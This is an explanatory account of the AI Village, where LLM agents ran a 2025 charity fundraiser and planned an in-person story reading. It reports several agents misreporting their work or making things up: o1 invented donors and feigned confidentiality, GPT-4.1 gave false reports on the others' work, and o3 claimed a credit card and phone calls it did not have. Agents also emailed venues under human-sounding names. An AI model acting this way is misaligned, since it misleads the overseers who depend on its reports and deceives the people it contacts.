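# The AI Village's charity fundraisers and in-person events, 2025–2026: what the agents did and what people did for them

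## How the AI Village works

The AI Village is an experiment in which AI agents from several companies share a group chat and work on a goal in the real world, while anyone can watch online. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop and can act (browse, type, send email) as well as answer. In spring 2025 the Village's agents raised $1,984 for two charities, and on 18 June 2025 they brought 23 people to a San Francisco park for a reading of a story the agents had written. Newer agents repeated both tasks in 2026, under different conditions, and raised $510 and drew 15 guests.

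The fundraising totals fell while the models improved, so the totals alone are a poor guide to what the agents could do. They also depend a good deal on how the experiment runs, who runs it, and who could talk to the agents during it.

### The proposal and the first version

The idea came largely from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of how very advanced AI might arrive. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, he proposed giving 100 agents their own computers, letting each pursue its own goal in its own way, and streaming it all. Kokotajlo writes in *My pitch for the AI Village* (2025) that he approached Sage, the non-profit that took up the idea, in August 2024. He compares the project to giving the same prompt to each version of Midjourney and viewing the pictures side by side, which shows how image generators have improved far better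 than a revenue chart does. The Village was to be "a qualitative benchmark for real-world autonomous agent capabilities and propensities". Running the same two tasks a year apart comes close to that kind of comparison, though it is somewhat less exact because the conditions changed along with the models.

What Sage launched in April 2025 was much smaller: four agents, four computers and one shared goal. The agents were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from Anthropic, and GPT-4o and o1, both from OpenAI. The staff asked them to choose a charity together and raise as much money for it as they could. "Make as much money as possible" had been a leading candidate for the first goal, a staff member explained in the comments under Kokotajlo's pitch, but the agents had no bank accounts. Giving them any was tricky, because they would probably leak the details through the livestream or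 their own notes. (The day before that comment, one of the agents had tweeted its own Twitter password.)

The staff swapped in new models as they came out. According to AI Digest's timeline, GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o on 15 April, o3 replaced o1 on 16 April, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 24 April. The staff added Claude Opus 4 on 23 May, a week into the planning of the event. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on both 2025 tasks from start to finish.

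### Staff and money

Sage is a US charity, and AI Digest is the part of it that makes interactive explainers about AI. In mid-2025 it had a staff of three. AI Digest's funding application, *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, gives their roles: Adam Binksmith is the director, Zak Miller leads on the Village, and Shoshannah Tekofsky handles outreach and writes. They wrote most of the accounts of what the agents did and also appear in the agents' chat. Simon Willison, a software developer who later looked into an unwelcome email from one of the agents, describes Sage on his blog as loosely affiliated with effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good.

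The same application lists the funders. Open Philanthropy had given AI Digest $550,000 the year before. For 2025 the Foresight Institute expected to give $100,000 specifically for the Village, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had made a first grant of $20,000. Kokotajlo, also an adviser to the project, gave $100,000 of his own. Joel Becker, who directs grants through the funding site Manifund, gave $71,700 over several rounds.

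The agents' running hours depend on AI Digest's funding. AI Digest wanted about $800,000 to continue at its existing size for a year, including $50,000 to run the models in the Village and its other demonstrations. Running the Village around the clock would have cost roughly another $500,000 a year. The agents therefore ran for about two hours a day, mostly on weekdays, during both of the 2025 efforts. The staff raised this to three hours in July 2025 and four in October. In the 2026 essay *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich, an outside observer, reports 27 agents running for eight hours a day.

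### One session, step by step

A session is the part of the day when the agents run. Within it, each agent goes round the same loop, which Binksmith, in *How the AI Village works*, sets out for the 2026 version:

1. The Village's server sends the model a prompt. This contains the staff's description of the agent's situation and tools, the agent's own memory, the latest chat messages, and the agent's recent actions together with its thoughts as it took them.
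2. The model replies with one action from a menu: click at these coordinates, type this text, run this command, post this message to the chat.
3. The server carries out the action on that agent's own Linux computer and takes a screenshot.
4. The screenshot goes into a new prompt, and the model picks its next action.
5. After 40 actions the server encourages the agent to write down whatever it wants to keep. The agent then starts afresh, with the new entry at the end of its memory.

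An agent therefore sees the screen only as a series of still pictures. To send one email, it clicks the compose button, gets a picture, clicks the address field, gets another picture, types, and so on, and any click can miss. In a July 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*, Binksmith said that the Claude models were good at judging where to click, while the older models from other companies often missed the button. The staff gave the non-Claude models an extra function that returns the coordinates of whatever they describe. All the agents could also run text commands, which might have spared them some clicking, but in 2025 they seldom did.

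Each agent had a Google account with email and documents. The staff withheld the passwords because they expected the agents to leak them on the stream. When Google logged an agent out, it had to find a staff member to log it back in. Some agents posted repeatedly in the chat and got other agents to email on their behalf.

### What carries over from one day to the next

Memory was simpler in 2025 than in the loop above. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that an agent could add a line to its notes after each chat message or computer session, and that the same model condensed the notes when they grew too long. In both versions, the model itself doesn't learn from the day's work. The next morning, an agent has only its notes, whatever it left on its computer or online (if it knows to look), and any reminders from the other agents.

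This matters much more for finding a venue than for asking a chatbot a single question. An agent has to email the venue and wait some days for a reply, which may well arrive while the agent is off. When the Village ran for two hours each weekday, it was idle for 158 of the week's 168 hours. A reply that arrives in those hours is useful only if some agent's notes still record that it asked. Binksmith concedes that even in 2026 an agent will sometimes forget that it has a Twitter account and never tweet again. By then the agents had a search tool that sends their questions about past days to another AI, which reads the chat transcript, but an agent has to realise that it has forgotten something before it will think of searching.

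When agents rewrite their memories, they also tend to keep conclusions and drop the doubts that came with them, which Kozobarich considers harder to correct than plain forgetting. After a few rewrites, a note that the agent "verified before reporting" may remain with no record of what it verified or how, and the next day's agent treats it as settled. One agent's false note can also end up in every agent's memory. While planning the 2025 event, the agents came to believe in a list of 93 contacts that had never existed. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that this took up more than eight hours of every agent's time.

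The agents held on to the goal itself much better. In 2025 the staff stated it once, in the chat, and included no reminder in the standing instructions. The agents were still pursuing it a month later, though with plenty of detours. The 2026 prompt includes a reminder.

### How people could reach the agents

In spring 2025, people reached the agents mainly through the group chat. Any visitor to the site could write in it, and the agents read visitors' messages alongside one another's. Binksmith recalls visitors who helped agents get unstuck, others who sent them on random quests, and the occasional troll. Tekofsky hints that the staff had to introduce moderation earlier than planned. The chat didn't distinguish staff from visitors, so the agents had to remember that Adam and Zak could often fix things. At one point, Claude Opus 4 kept a running record in memory of which visitors were helpful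 and which it should not trust.

A week after the launch, Binksmith's *Introducing the AI Village* described the models in one sentence as both running autonomously and getting regular input from humans in chat. Both were true, so the word "autonomous" needs some care in any account of that first season.

Email was the second route. Venues, donors and guests could write to an agent's own address, and the agents could write to a help desk that reached the staff. They used the help desk for lost logins and broken documents, and once, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, to ask whether a human could make a phone call for them because they could not speak. The agents and the public could also reach each other through social media. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, her first-hand account of running the park reading, Schiavo says she saw the agents' request for a facilitator on Twitter the day before the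 event, offered to do it, and got an email back from Claude 3.7 Sonnet fifteen minutes later.

AI Digest closed the chat to the public later that summer. The rule that agents need staff approval before contacting strangers also came after the two 2025 efforts.

### Counting the days

The Village numbers its days by the calendar, weekends included, and Day 1 is 2 April 2025. That makes 30 April Day 29 and 31 May Day 60, so 18 June, the date of the park reading, is Day 78. (Binksmith's FAQ puts the start at 1 April. Counting from there would move the reading to Day 79, which does not match the Village's own pages.)

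Sources disagree about how long things took mostly because they mix this count with a count of the days on which the agents ran. The fundraiser lasted 38 calendar days, from 2 April (Day 1) to 9 May (Day 38), but Tekofsky's recap gives "30 days" at about two hours each. The 38 days include 28 weekdays, and the timeline lists 66 hours of running time, which would be 33 two-hour sessions. The 30 therefore looks like a rounded count of running days that includes a few weekend sessions. The recap is also inconsistent in how it counts days. It says GPT-4o left on the 12th day, although the departure date, 15 April, is Day 14. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet's departure, it gives the 23rd day, which is the calendar number.

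AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), the page for the event goal, gives its length as 33 days, counting from Day 45 (16 May), when the goal began, to Day 78. That period includes 24 weekdays, which matches the timeline's 48 hours of running time at two hours a day. AI Digest's recap instead gives 26 days and reports that by "day 20" the staff had told the agents to give up on venues. Both figures are correct if weekdays are counted from 14 May, when the agents were officially on holiday but had already begun to plan. The goal page dates the same staff message to Day 70 (10 June), which is the twentieth weekday on that count.

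Clock times on the goal pages also need correcting. They seem to be in universal time, seven hours ahead of San Francisco in summer, while the day numbers follow California time. An event held in the park on the evening of Day 78 is therefore listed under that day with an early-morning time.

### How good the sources are

Nearly everything on record about the four efforts comes from AI Digest. Its staff wrote the recaps after watching the sessions, and they could read the agents' memories. They were also describing their own project while raising money for it, though the recaps cover failures at least as much as successes, which is some reassurance.

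Viewers can read the logs from any day, including the chat, the agents' reasoning and their notes, and in 2026 AI Digest released more than a year of transcripts to researchers. The logs show what an agent wrote and clicked, but not whether what it wrote was true. Kozobarich describes agents who spent a day looking for a document that had never existed. When humans told them so, the agents didn't believe them because of their own record of the search.

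The goal pages are the most convenient source and the least reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories on the event page and on AI Digest's page about the first fundraiser, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the one on AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026). All three carry a warning that they might contain inaccuracies. For example, the page on the park reading gives about 25 attendees, while the staff's recap gives 23. The chat messages that these pages quote, with a name and a time attached, are more trustworthy than the narrative around them.

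There are few outside witnesses. Schiavo is the best one for the 2025 reading, which she ran as a volunteer. For the 2026 event, the staff assigned her to the agents as their organiser, so she is closer to a participant in that case. Kozobarich followed the daily runs as a field observer and took no part in them.

The sample would be very small even if the record were perfect. Tekofsky calls the Village "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment". It can show that agents did something once, but it gives little evidence of how often they would do it again. There is also only one instance of each model, with one memory, so nobody can tell whether a habit comes from the model or from the notes that instance had accumulated. Becker made much the same complaint in a comment on the funding application when he gave the project more money. He said he did not know how far to trust the set-up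 and that the effective sample size was tiny.

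## The first fundraiser: $1,984 for two charities, April–May 2025

The staff gave the four agents their fundraising goal on 2 April 2025. By the end of that day, according to Tekofsky, the agents had picked Helen Keller International, opened a donation page and set up a Twitter account. They spent the other 37 days trying to get people to notice the fundraiser, much of it on email forms and shared documents.

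### The first day

Helen Keller International runs a programme that gives vitamin A supplements to young children in Africa and Asia, which lowers their risk of dying. The programme is recommended by GiveWell, which estimates how much good charities do per dollar, and the agents relied on GiveWell's numbers. On Day 1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote in the chat that the programme saves a life for about $3,500, which was also the agents' fundraising target for the charity.

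A week after the launch, Binksmith wrote that the agents chose "after much deliberation" and that o1 had made a comparison spreadsheet. AI Digest calls the deliberation brief, which is probably right, since the agents also opened the donation page that day. They did look at other ways of ranking charities. According to AI Digest's profile *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, that agent once reported on a Forbes list of the charities that receive the most private donations, with Feeding America among the top three. Such a list measures how much money a charity takes in, not how much good the next dollar does.

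Two agents then tried to open a page on JustGiving, a site where anyone can collect donations for a charity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet created one under the account name "Claude Sonnet". Claude 3.5 Sonnet got stuck at the sign-up form's "I'm not a robot" box. Visitors in the chat told it that ticking the box was its own decision. Tekofsky writes that the Claude models refused to tick it, but AI Digest's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* says the agent tried several times and concluded each time that it could not complete the check.

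AI Digest credits Claude 3.7 Sonnet with creating the successful page, but does not record whether that agent encountered the same box, or whether a person ticked it or confirmed an identity on the agent's behalf. The agents can't have received the donations themselves, because they had no bank accounts. The appeal on their second page, JustGiving's *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium*, promised that donations would go directly to the charity, so there may have been no payment step for the agents to complete.

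### Twitter, the press release and a second charity

Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran the Twitter account and posted regular updates. When a viewer suggested a profile picture, Claude used ChatGPT to draw the four agents in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Digital Watch's short news summary, *Virtual AI agents tested in social good experiment*, reports that Claude made several versions and let viewers vote. By 23 April the account had 177 followers. Claude also hosted a question-and-answer session, sent a press release and wrote a post for the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement.

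Some would-be donors in the European Union could not give to a US-based charity through the first page, so by mid-April the agents had opened a second one for Malaria Consortium, which gives young children preventive malaria medicine during the rainy season, when the disease spreads most. They set another target of $3,500, for a total of $7,000. The appeal text is fluent and mostly accurate, but it promises that "100% of your donation" goes to the charity's work, while JustGiving states on the same page that charities pay a small fee. According to a notice at the bottom, the charity had not given permission for the appeal or reviewed its text, and could spend the money on anything it liked.

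Late in the campaign, on 6 May (Day 35), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was posting tweets as the "Mosquito Executives", corporate mosquitoes who panic because people keep donating to malaria prevention. In one emergency memo, their chief executive warned staff that "our Q2 projections are DISASTROUS". AI Digest reports that the series got the campaign's best engagement, but the running totals below show that hardly any money followed.

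On the last day, 9 May, with less than three hours to go, none of the agents could open the shared planning documents. Only o3 could see the spreadsheets, which it had made, so it copied updates into the chat. Both of the agents' Twitter accounts were suspended or inaccessible, according to AI Digest's machine-written summary. If so, the problem was temporary, because the agents were recruiting on Twitter again in June. Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent part of the session emailing a supporter who had offered one unit of the cryptocurrency Solana for the malaria page.

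The agents also posted an appeal on the EA Forum in the fundraiser's final hours. It mistakenly said that $100 would protect about 67 children from vitamin A deficiency, although the same post put the supplement's cost at about $1 per child per year. Dividing $100 by the malaria programme's cost of $1.50 per treatment cycle gives 67. The appeal listed a running total of $1,984, the same as the final total, so it seems to have raised nothing.

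### What each agent contributed

Tekofsky calls Claude 3.7 Sonnet "unambiguously our top performer", with good reason, since it created the donation page, the Twitter account, the press release and the forum post. But it was inefficient. According to AI Digest's profile, it spent three computer sessions writing up its plans for Twitter before it posted anything.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted much the same jobs and did them worse. When a visitor asked if it would like to be upgraded, it declined and promised to improve. Around Day 13 it announced that it had finished drafting a press release, then repeated the announcement in the same words for days, even after noticing the repetition ("I notice I'm repeating myself"). In its last 22 minutes of logged activity, on 23 April, it started five computer sessions, four of them to verify the donation pages or totals. The staff replaced it with Gemini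 2.5 Pro the next day. AI Digest attributes the change to memory problems.

GPT-4o mostly used the agents' pause function, first for a few seconds, then for a minute, and then for 12 hours at the start of one day's session. The staff never worked out why. Its replacement, GPT-4.1, stayed active but was arguably worse for the team. It made false reports about what the other agents had done, took on jobs such as opening a Twitter account and then dropped them, and wrote documents that nobody used. The staff eventually asked it to pause.

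o1 was good at research and bad with a mouse. It worked slowly as well: AI Digest's *o1* logs 75 computer actions an hour, against 149 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the agents divided up the social networks, o1 took Reddit, and its time there ended with a ban.

The agents that joined later had narrower roles. o3, which replaced o1, made images in ChatGPT and the design site Canva. Tekofsky thought Gemini 2.5 Pro's main achievement was sharing a banner image with the other agents through the file-sharing service LimeWire after everyone had failed with Google Drive. The staff had always planned to swap in newer models, so replacing an agent did not necessarily mean it had done badly. The team lost some time with each replacement because the new agent had to learn the campaign from scratch.

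### Why sending an email could take six days

The agents' own reports suggest that they had trouble sending email because they could not tell which field they were typing in. o1 described trying to send the press release to Blick, a Swiss news outlet. It typed the correct address, then the subject line, then the text, but Gmail "kept treating the subject line as part of the 'To' field", so o1 knew what belonged in each field. AI Digest's summary gives a different explanation, stating that several agents could not work out that the "To" field needs an email address.

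A missed click would explain it. If the click meant to move the cursor to the subject line misses, the agent types the subject after the address and the body into the subject line. It then has to notice the mistake in a screenshot, clear the fields and start again, with the same chance of missing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet once described this sequence when it finally emailed the help desk after a couple of restarts.

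Emails with attachments were harder to send, and o1 spent six days, over many sessions, trying to send one with the press release. It got the recipient wrong, then fixed that but lost the subject, then attached the wrong type of file, then opened the window for inserting photos. It ended several of its reports by admitting that it had not sent the email yet. On 15 April it was checking for a bounced message from a generic-sounding "local news" press address that it seems to have guessed.

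The agents also had trouble sharing files on Google Drive. An agent would make a document visible to anyone with the link and post the link, but the others would get a "Page Not Found" error. AI Digest gives no cause. The error suggests a wrong URL more than a missing permission, and an agent can easily get a character wrong when copying a long random string from a screenshot. The agents treated it as a permissions problem. They rechecked the settings, tested links in private browser windows, wrote to the help desk, and made fallback spreadsheets that failed in the same way. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to share files with specific colleagues instead, it typed their email addresses into the message box. It succeeded after Zak Miller told it to "just add the email addresses, nothing else".

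The agents hardly needed to share documents, because they could write text of almost any length in seconds and post it in their group chat. Binksmith attributes the habit partly to their prompt, which mentioned their Google accounts and may have encouraged them to use them, and partly to their acting out what a human professional does. By Day 8, when the campaign had perhaps a dozen donors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written strategic action plans, a donor-tracking system, social media schedules and an analysis of whether to re-evaluate the goal.

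Binksmith eventually told the agents in the chat that this was inefficient and suggested they talk to each other instead. They agreed and banned Google Docs, but then wrote documents in LibreOffice, the word processor on their own machines, and couldn't share them with anyone. They may not have realized this, because until Day 35 they seem to have thought they were all using the same computer.

### Reddit, and two inventions

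o1 wanted to post about the fundraiser on Reddit, but newcomers have trouble posting in some forums there, so it first had to earn "karma", the points users gain when others vote for their comments. It took o1 five attempts to post one comment, a thank-you that began "I am o1", on a thread that compared it favourably with another OpenAI model. Reddit suspended the account for being a bot before the plan got any further.

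Reddit was trying to keep out automated accounts, and o1's was openly automated, so more skill at using a computer would not have solved this problem. The same is true of the robot check at JustGiving and the "suspicious login" warning that kept o1 out of Twitter. Better screen-reading would have fixed the email failures, but these obstacles depend on what websites choose to allow.

The fabrications are more worrying than the missed clicks, though they did little damage in this campaign. Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided to thank the donors by email, reasonably expecting that this would make them more likely to give again. It opened Gmail and drafted the whole message, but it had no donor's address, so it made one up. When the email failed, the agent tried to debug it as a technical fault until a human pointed out that the address wasn't real. According to Tekofsky, the agent never asked itself whether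 it was able to do the task at all.

o1's invention was less innocent, or at any rate looked worse. Binksmith pressed it on the fundraising strategy and its talk of "major donors". o1 replied that there were three philanthropists who had supported the charity before, and a family foundation with an interest in global health. Binksmith was sceptical, and o1 answered that it was "not at liberty to confirm or deny any specific identities just yet". None of these donors existed. A human fundraiser who told the director this would be lying. With o1 it is harder to say, since a model that is producing the sort of thing a fundraiser says will produce confidentiality as readily as donors.

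### Visitors in the chat

Visitors soon began to distract the agents. Nineteen minutes after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's message about the cost of saving a life, a visitor called PracticalSlug asked o1 to play the word game Wordle, and o1 guessed "CRADH". Over the following weeks, visitors got the agents to plan a four-day trip to Warsaw, play the drawing game Gartic Phone, watch cat videos, and attempt an OnlyFans page. Claude 3.7 Sonnet built a version of the arcade game Arkanoid for an Italian visitor, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote maths exercises in Spanish for somebody's daughter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet briefly explored the connection between Effective Altruism and EA Sports, the video game publisher, though it did turn some requests down.

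These models' makers train them to help whoever is talking to them, and many people were doing so in the chat. The instruction to raise money had also come from the chat, so a request for a game reached the agents in the same way. It is perhaps more surprising that the agents kept returning to the fundraiser.

Other visitors helped by suggesting the profile picture and telling agents what had gone wrong on their screens. One, using the name ConvincingLark, offered to match other people's donations at 200%. Binksmith thinks they helped because the models are likeable and because it is endearing to watch something that seems intelligent struggle towards a goal. He adds that most messages came from people who stuck around, and that they tended to be helpful.

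### When the money came in, and who gave it

Several running totals survive, some from published accounts and others from notes that the agents kept in memory.

| Date | Helen Keller International | Malaria Consortium | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| About one week in | $257 to $300 | none yet reported | $257 to $300 |
| About 15 April | not given separately | not given separately | $400 |
| 23 April | $1,451 from 16 supporters | $253 from 4 supporters | $1,704 |
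| 9 May | $1,481 from 17 supporters | $503 from 9 supporters | $1,984 |

The first-week range runs from Digital Watch's figure to the one in Binksmith's post. The $400 comes from o1's memory just before o1 was removed and might have been some days out of date. The figures for 23 April come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory, which gives a combined total of $1,678 although its two parts add up to $1,704. The $26 gap is about the value of a £20 donation listed in the notes, which the agent had apparently added in one line and not in the other. JustGiving's closed malaria page shows $502.26, in line with the agents' $503.

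Although they struggled to send email, the agents raised 28.3% of their $7,000 target in this first attempt. By their own estimate of $3,500 per child's life saved, the money would save about 0.57 lives in expectation.

About $1,300, or roughly two-thirds of the total, seems to have arrived between o1's note and 23 April. AI Digest doesn't explain the jump. Gifts to Helen Keller International averaged about $90 by then, so a few large ones would account for most of it. After 23 April the campaign raised only $280, including $30 for Helen Keller International, even though the agents did their most original marketing in that period. Those weeks included the mosquito tweets, o3's image work, the last-day scramble, and all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's time on the fundraiser.

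Digital Watch reports that most of the early donations came from people who were watching the experiment. AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) names people following the agents' progress as the main source of donations across the whole 2025 campaign, and attributes the 2026 agents' total of $510 mainly to a smaller and less excited audience. The individual donors on record fit this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's notes list the first four gifts to Malaria Consortium, two of them under the names ImaginativeLocust and HorribleSwan, which look just like the names of visitors in the Village chat. Two of the four donors left messages that praised the agents and didn't mention malaria, "Good work, agents!" and "Good job Claude!".

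Press attention doesn't seem to have come from the agents' outreach either. The technology news site TechCrunch covered the Village and interviewed Binksmith, but according to AI Digest's funding application, TechCrunch had approached the staff. The agents spent days on a press release, but no article is known to have resulted from it.

### $8.27 an hour

One sceptical reader of Tekofsky's recap calculated that the agents raised $8.27 per agent-hour, dividing $1,984 by 240 agent-hours (four agents working two hours a day for 30 days). The reader concluded that human fundraisers need not worry about their jobs for now. The agents had probably used more in resources than they raised, staff had steered them away from dead ends, and some of the donors may have given out of pity.

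Sage's budget allows a rough check of the claim about resources. Sage planned to spend $50,000 a year on running models, which is about $5,200 for 38 days, or 2.6 times what the agents raised. But the $50,000 also covered other demonstrations, and it was for the 12 months from May 2025, when the fundraiser was nearly over.

A closer figure comes from Binksmith's July interview with The Cognitive Revolution, where he estimated the Village's model costs at about $3,000 a month. Divided by the 60 hours the host used, that is $50 an hour, though the host said $500 and Binksmith did not correct the error. Split among four agents, it is $12.50 per agent-hour, compared with the $8.27 raised per agent-hour. The models therefore cost about $1.50 for every dollar they raised. The staff's estimate including servers was nearer $3,700 a month, or almost $1.90 per dollar raised. The spring bill could have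 been somewhat different, because the line-up of agents had changed by July and some prices had fallen. For the campaign to break even, the model bill would have had to be about a third lower, not counting the time of the three staff members.

So the sceptic is very likely right that the fundraiser lost money. The staff never presented it as a cheap way to raise funds. Binksmith made the more modest claim that the agents could run a whole campaign, given a goal in a sentence or two and "some help from human chat".

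The hourly rate is weaker evidence of what the agents could do, because it mostly reflects how many people were watching and how generous they felt. The hours counted include o1's six days with one email and any of GPT-4o's 12 idle hours that fell within a session. If the staff had run Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone and the same people had watched and given the same amounts, the rate would have been about $33 an hour, with no improvement in any model. The rate also depends on the hours assumed, and using the 66 hours in AI Digest's timeline would lower it to $7.52.

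Nobody has the data to settle the critique's point about pity. The donors' messages read more like encouragement than pity, but Binksmith's remark that it is endearing to watch the agents struggle suggests that the two are close. If he is right, the agents' incompetence may have helped the fundraiser. Four anonymous humans would have made far fewer mistakes, but might not have had an audience. When a reader asked the staff whether such humans would have raised more or less, they had no prediction.

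## Planning the park event: story, venue, guests and facilitator, May–June 2025

The staff let the agents choose their second goal, and the agents chose to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They wrote the story fairly quickly but never found a venue. The event went ahead only because the staff told them on 10 June to stop looking and use a park.

### How the agents chose

Over the weekend of 10 and 11 May 2025, with no staff supervising, the agents drafted a final report on the fundraiser and began planning "One-Million-Reach", according to AI Digest's timeline. Nothing seems to have come of the plan. The staff then gave the agents a few days' holiday, which they spent mostly writing fiction. According to AI Digest's *Holiday*, the timeline page for that week, o3 proposed that they take turns adding a sentence to a story. The story opened with four digital friends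 discovering a shimmering portal, and it had reached sentence 154 when Binksmith came into the chat on 13 May to ask what the agents were doing.

He asked them to discuss their next big goal instead, and passed on suggestions from viewers. The agents could build a website about AI safety, play Pokémon, write interactive fiction, or organise a physical event for 100 people, which was Binksmith's favourite. The agents preferred the interactive fiction. The staff hinted that this was, in the words of AI Digest's recap, "slightly underwhelming" for a team of leading models. The agents then proposed combining it with the event, an idea that had come from Twitter, and settled on this on 14 May. The next day Binksmith posted the wording of the goal in the chat and asked whether they wanted any edits.

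The agents were only partly free to choose their goal. They came up with the story more or less by themselves, but a viewer thought of the event, and Binksmith had told the agents how the staff would weigh up possible goals. A gentle hint from the person who runs the experiment was probably close to an instruction. Adding the event also made the goal much harder. The models can write a story in the chat within minutes, but an event needs a place and guests, and the agents had no money or phone.

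### Six models, four at a time

Six models worked on the event, though never more than four at once.

| Agent | Company | Time on the project | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | throughout | story outline, slides, sign-up form, Twitter |
| o3 | OpenAI | throughout | venue search, choice of park |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | throughout | pictures |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | until 19 or 22 May | most of the story's text |
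| o4-mini | OpenAI | one to three days in May | briefly, the venue search |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | from 22 or 23 May | venue emails, checking the sign-ups |

The dates of the two swaps are uncertain. AI Digest's timeline dates o4-mini's arrival to 22 May and its replacement by Claude Opus 4 to 23 May, but AI Digest's page on the goal gives Day 48 (19 May) and Day 51 (22 May). The page also quotes a message, stamped Day 48, in which Binksmith tells o4-mini that it joined that day. The stamp is better evidence than either summary, so o4-mini probably lasted three days.

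On its first day, o4-mini said the story was about 4,500 words long, although it had never opened the draft. Binksmith replied, "o4-mini, I think you're making a bunch of stuff up." He told it that a new arrival didn't need to know all the answers, and that inventing them would confuse the viewers and the other agents.

On 22 May, Gemini got stuck in a computer session it was trying to leave. Leaving requires a particular command, but Gemini instead sent more than 40 chat messages in a row saying that it would now stop using the computer. Binksmith then stepped in.

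### Writing *Resonance*

The agents' story, *Resonance*, grew out of the holiday game, which already had "Resonance Echoes" and a form of government called "Prismatic Governance". On 14 May Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote an outline about Elian Voss, a "Resonance Cartographer" who lives in a city under Prismatic Governance. In the story, Elian discovers that the government is harvesting an energy called flux from its citizens. GPT-4.1 expanded the outline into scenes, with three points at which the audience would vote on what Elian does next. A visitor called FunnyMeadowlark had to tell GPT-4.1 several times to stop posting status updates and get on with the story.

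Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that the agents had no trouble writing, which he considers a favourite job of language models. They had more trouble keeping track of what they had written. In AI Digest's recap, GPT-4.1 writes the whole story in the chat within the first hours and Sonnet turns it into slides. But according to the day-by-day record, no slides existed at the end of the session on 15 May. When o4-mini tried to share the draft on 19 May, nobody could find it in Google Drive, because it consisted of fragments in several documents. Five days earlier, the agents had saved to memory Binksmith's request that they stop writing Google Docs, with a flag saying never to delete it.

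The agents built the finished version as a Google Slides presentation, with one piece of the story on each slide, and embedded it in a small website. According to the recap, Sonnet made the slides, but Binksmith thought Opus had. Both may be right, since several agents worked on the deck at different times. Slides are easy for people to read aloud from, but they were an odd choice because an agent has to inspect a deck one screenshot at a time, and a branching story has many slides that must lead to the right place. An attendee later suggested to Schiavo that the agents would have avoided some of the plot's problems by working in plain text.

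Gemini made the pictures. It tried the image generator Craiyon, which was extremely slow, and Microsoft Copilot, which returned errors, before getting some usable portraits of Elian from a third site, DeepAI. None of them reached the slides, which used much cruder art. Gemini first tried to post an image in the chat by converting it into a long string of text, but the chat cut the string off. It then emailed one picture to all the other agents, who ignored it. After that, Gemini stopped trying and apparently forgot that the pictures existed. The staff found them on its computer after the event.

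### Eight emails to venues

o3 took charge of finding a venue. On 15 May it searched Peerspace, a site for renting event spaces, and found three options priced between $460 and $920, along with free rooms at the San Francisco Public Library. When the question of payment came up, o3 proposed to charge "the shared Agent Village credit card". Binksmith answered, "There is no agent village credit card, I think that's a hallucination." The agents switched to talk of crowdfunding and ticket sales.

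Even after the correction about the card, the agents still believed they had money. Binksmith recalls that they thought they had a budget of $2,000, when the staff had given them nothing. (That is close to what they had just raised for the charities, but he doesn't connect the two.) As a result, they pursued venues they could not afford, ranking them in spreadsheets and comparing their wheelchair access and audio-visual equipment. This would have been reasonable with $2,000, but a human organiser with no money would start by asking who lends out a room for free.

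They also contacted very few venues. AI Digest counted eight emails to venues over the whole project, one from o3, three from Sonnet and four from Opus. Binksmith estimates that the search took around 14 days, or 28 hours of running time, so the agents sent about one email every three and a half hours. They had the same trouble with Gmail's forms as in the fundraiser, and they spent much of the rest of their time on research they never used in an email.

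The agents did find real obstacles. On 16 May o3 found that the County Fair Building in San Francisco seats 280 people but requires applications 30 days ahead. By 26 May the agents had also tried the San Francisco Public Library, the Mission Recreation Center, the Ohana Floor of the Salesforce Tower and a LinkedIn programme. Each required a permit, more notice than the agents could give, or 501(c)(3) status, the American tax status for charities. Sage is a US charity, so the agents might have met the last condition by asking its staff to apply.

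One venue, the Melody in San Francisco, quoted between $7,500 and $15,500. This is presumably the venue that Sonnet negotiates with by email in the recap before learning that the price is $7,500. Even the lower figure was nearly four times the budget the agents had imagined. Replies from real venues were certainly rare, but because of this quote, Binksmith's recollection that there were none can't be quite right.

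A visitor in the chat suggested that venue managers would take Sonnet's emails for spam because it signed them as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agents then chose human-sounding names. Sonnet became Claude Sinclair and o3 became Olivia Zhao, whose initials Binksmith explains as an O and a Z that looks a bit like a 3. The other agents began to call o3 Olivia among themselves. The visitor was probably right about the spam, but an AI that writes to a business as Olivia Zhao is passing itself off as a person. AI Digest doesn't report whether any venue received an email under these names. o3 later insisted to Schiavo that this was its name and that it owned a mobile phone.

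### The library and the telephone

The Melody was too expensive, so the agents looked for free venues, and Opus proposed the Oakland public library. They emailed the library but got no answer. As the planned date approached, Opus concluded that somebody would have to phone.

None of the agents could make the call. The models in the Village took in text and images and produced text, so a call would have needed one program to turn the librarian's speech into text, another to read out the agent's replies, and an internet phone service to connect both to a telephone line. These all exist, and an agent could in theory have combined them on its own computer, but phone services tend to ask new customers for a phone number or proof of identity, which the agents didn't have. The agents also had to wait for a new screenshot after every action, so they would have replied very slowly.

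Of the three agents most involved, Opus recognised that it couldn't make the call, and Sonnet emailed the staff's help desk to ask a human to make it. The third, o3, assured everyone that it had the calls covered, and at one point claimed to be on the phone with Zak Miller, a staff member.

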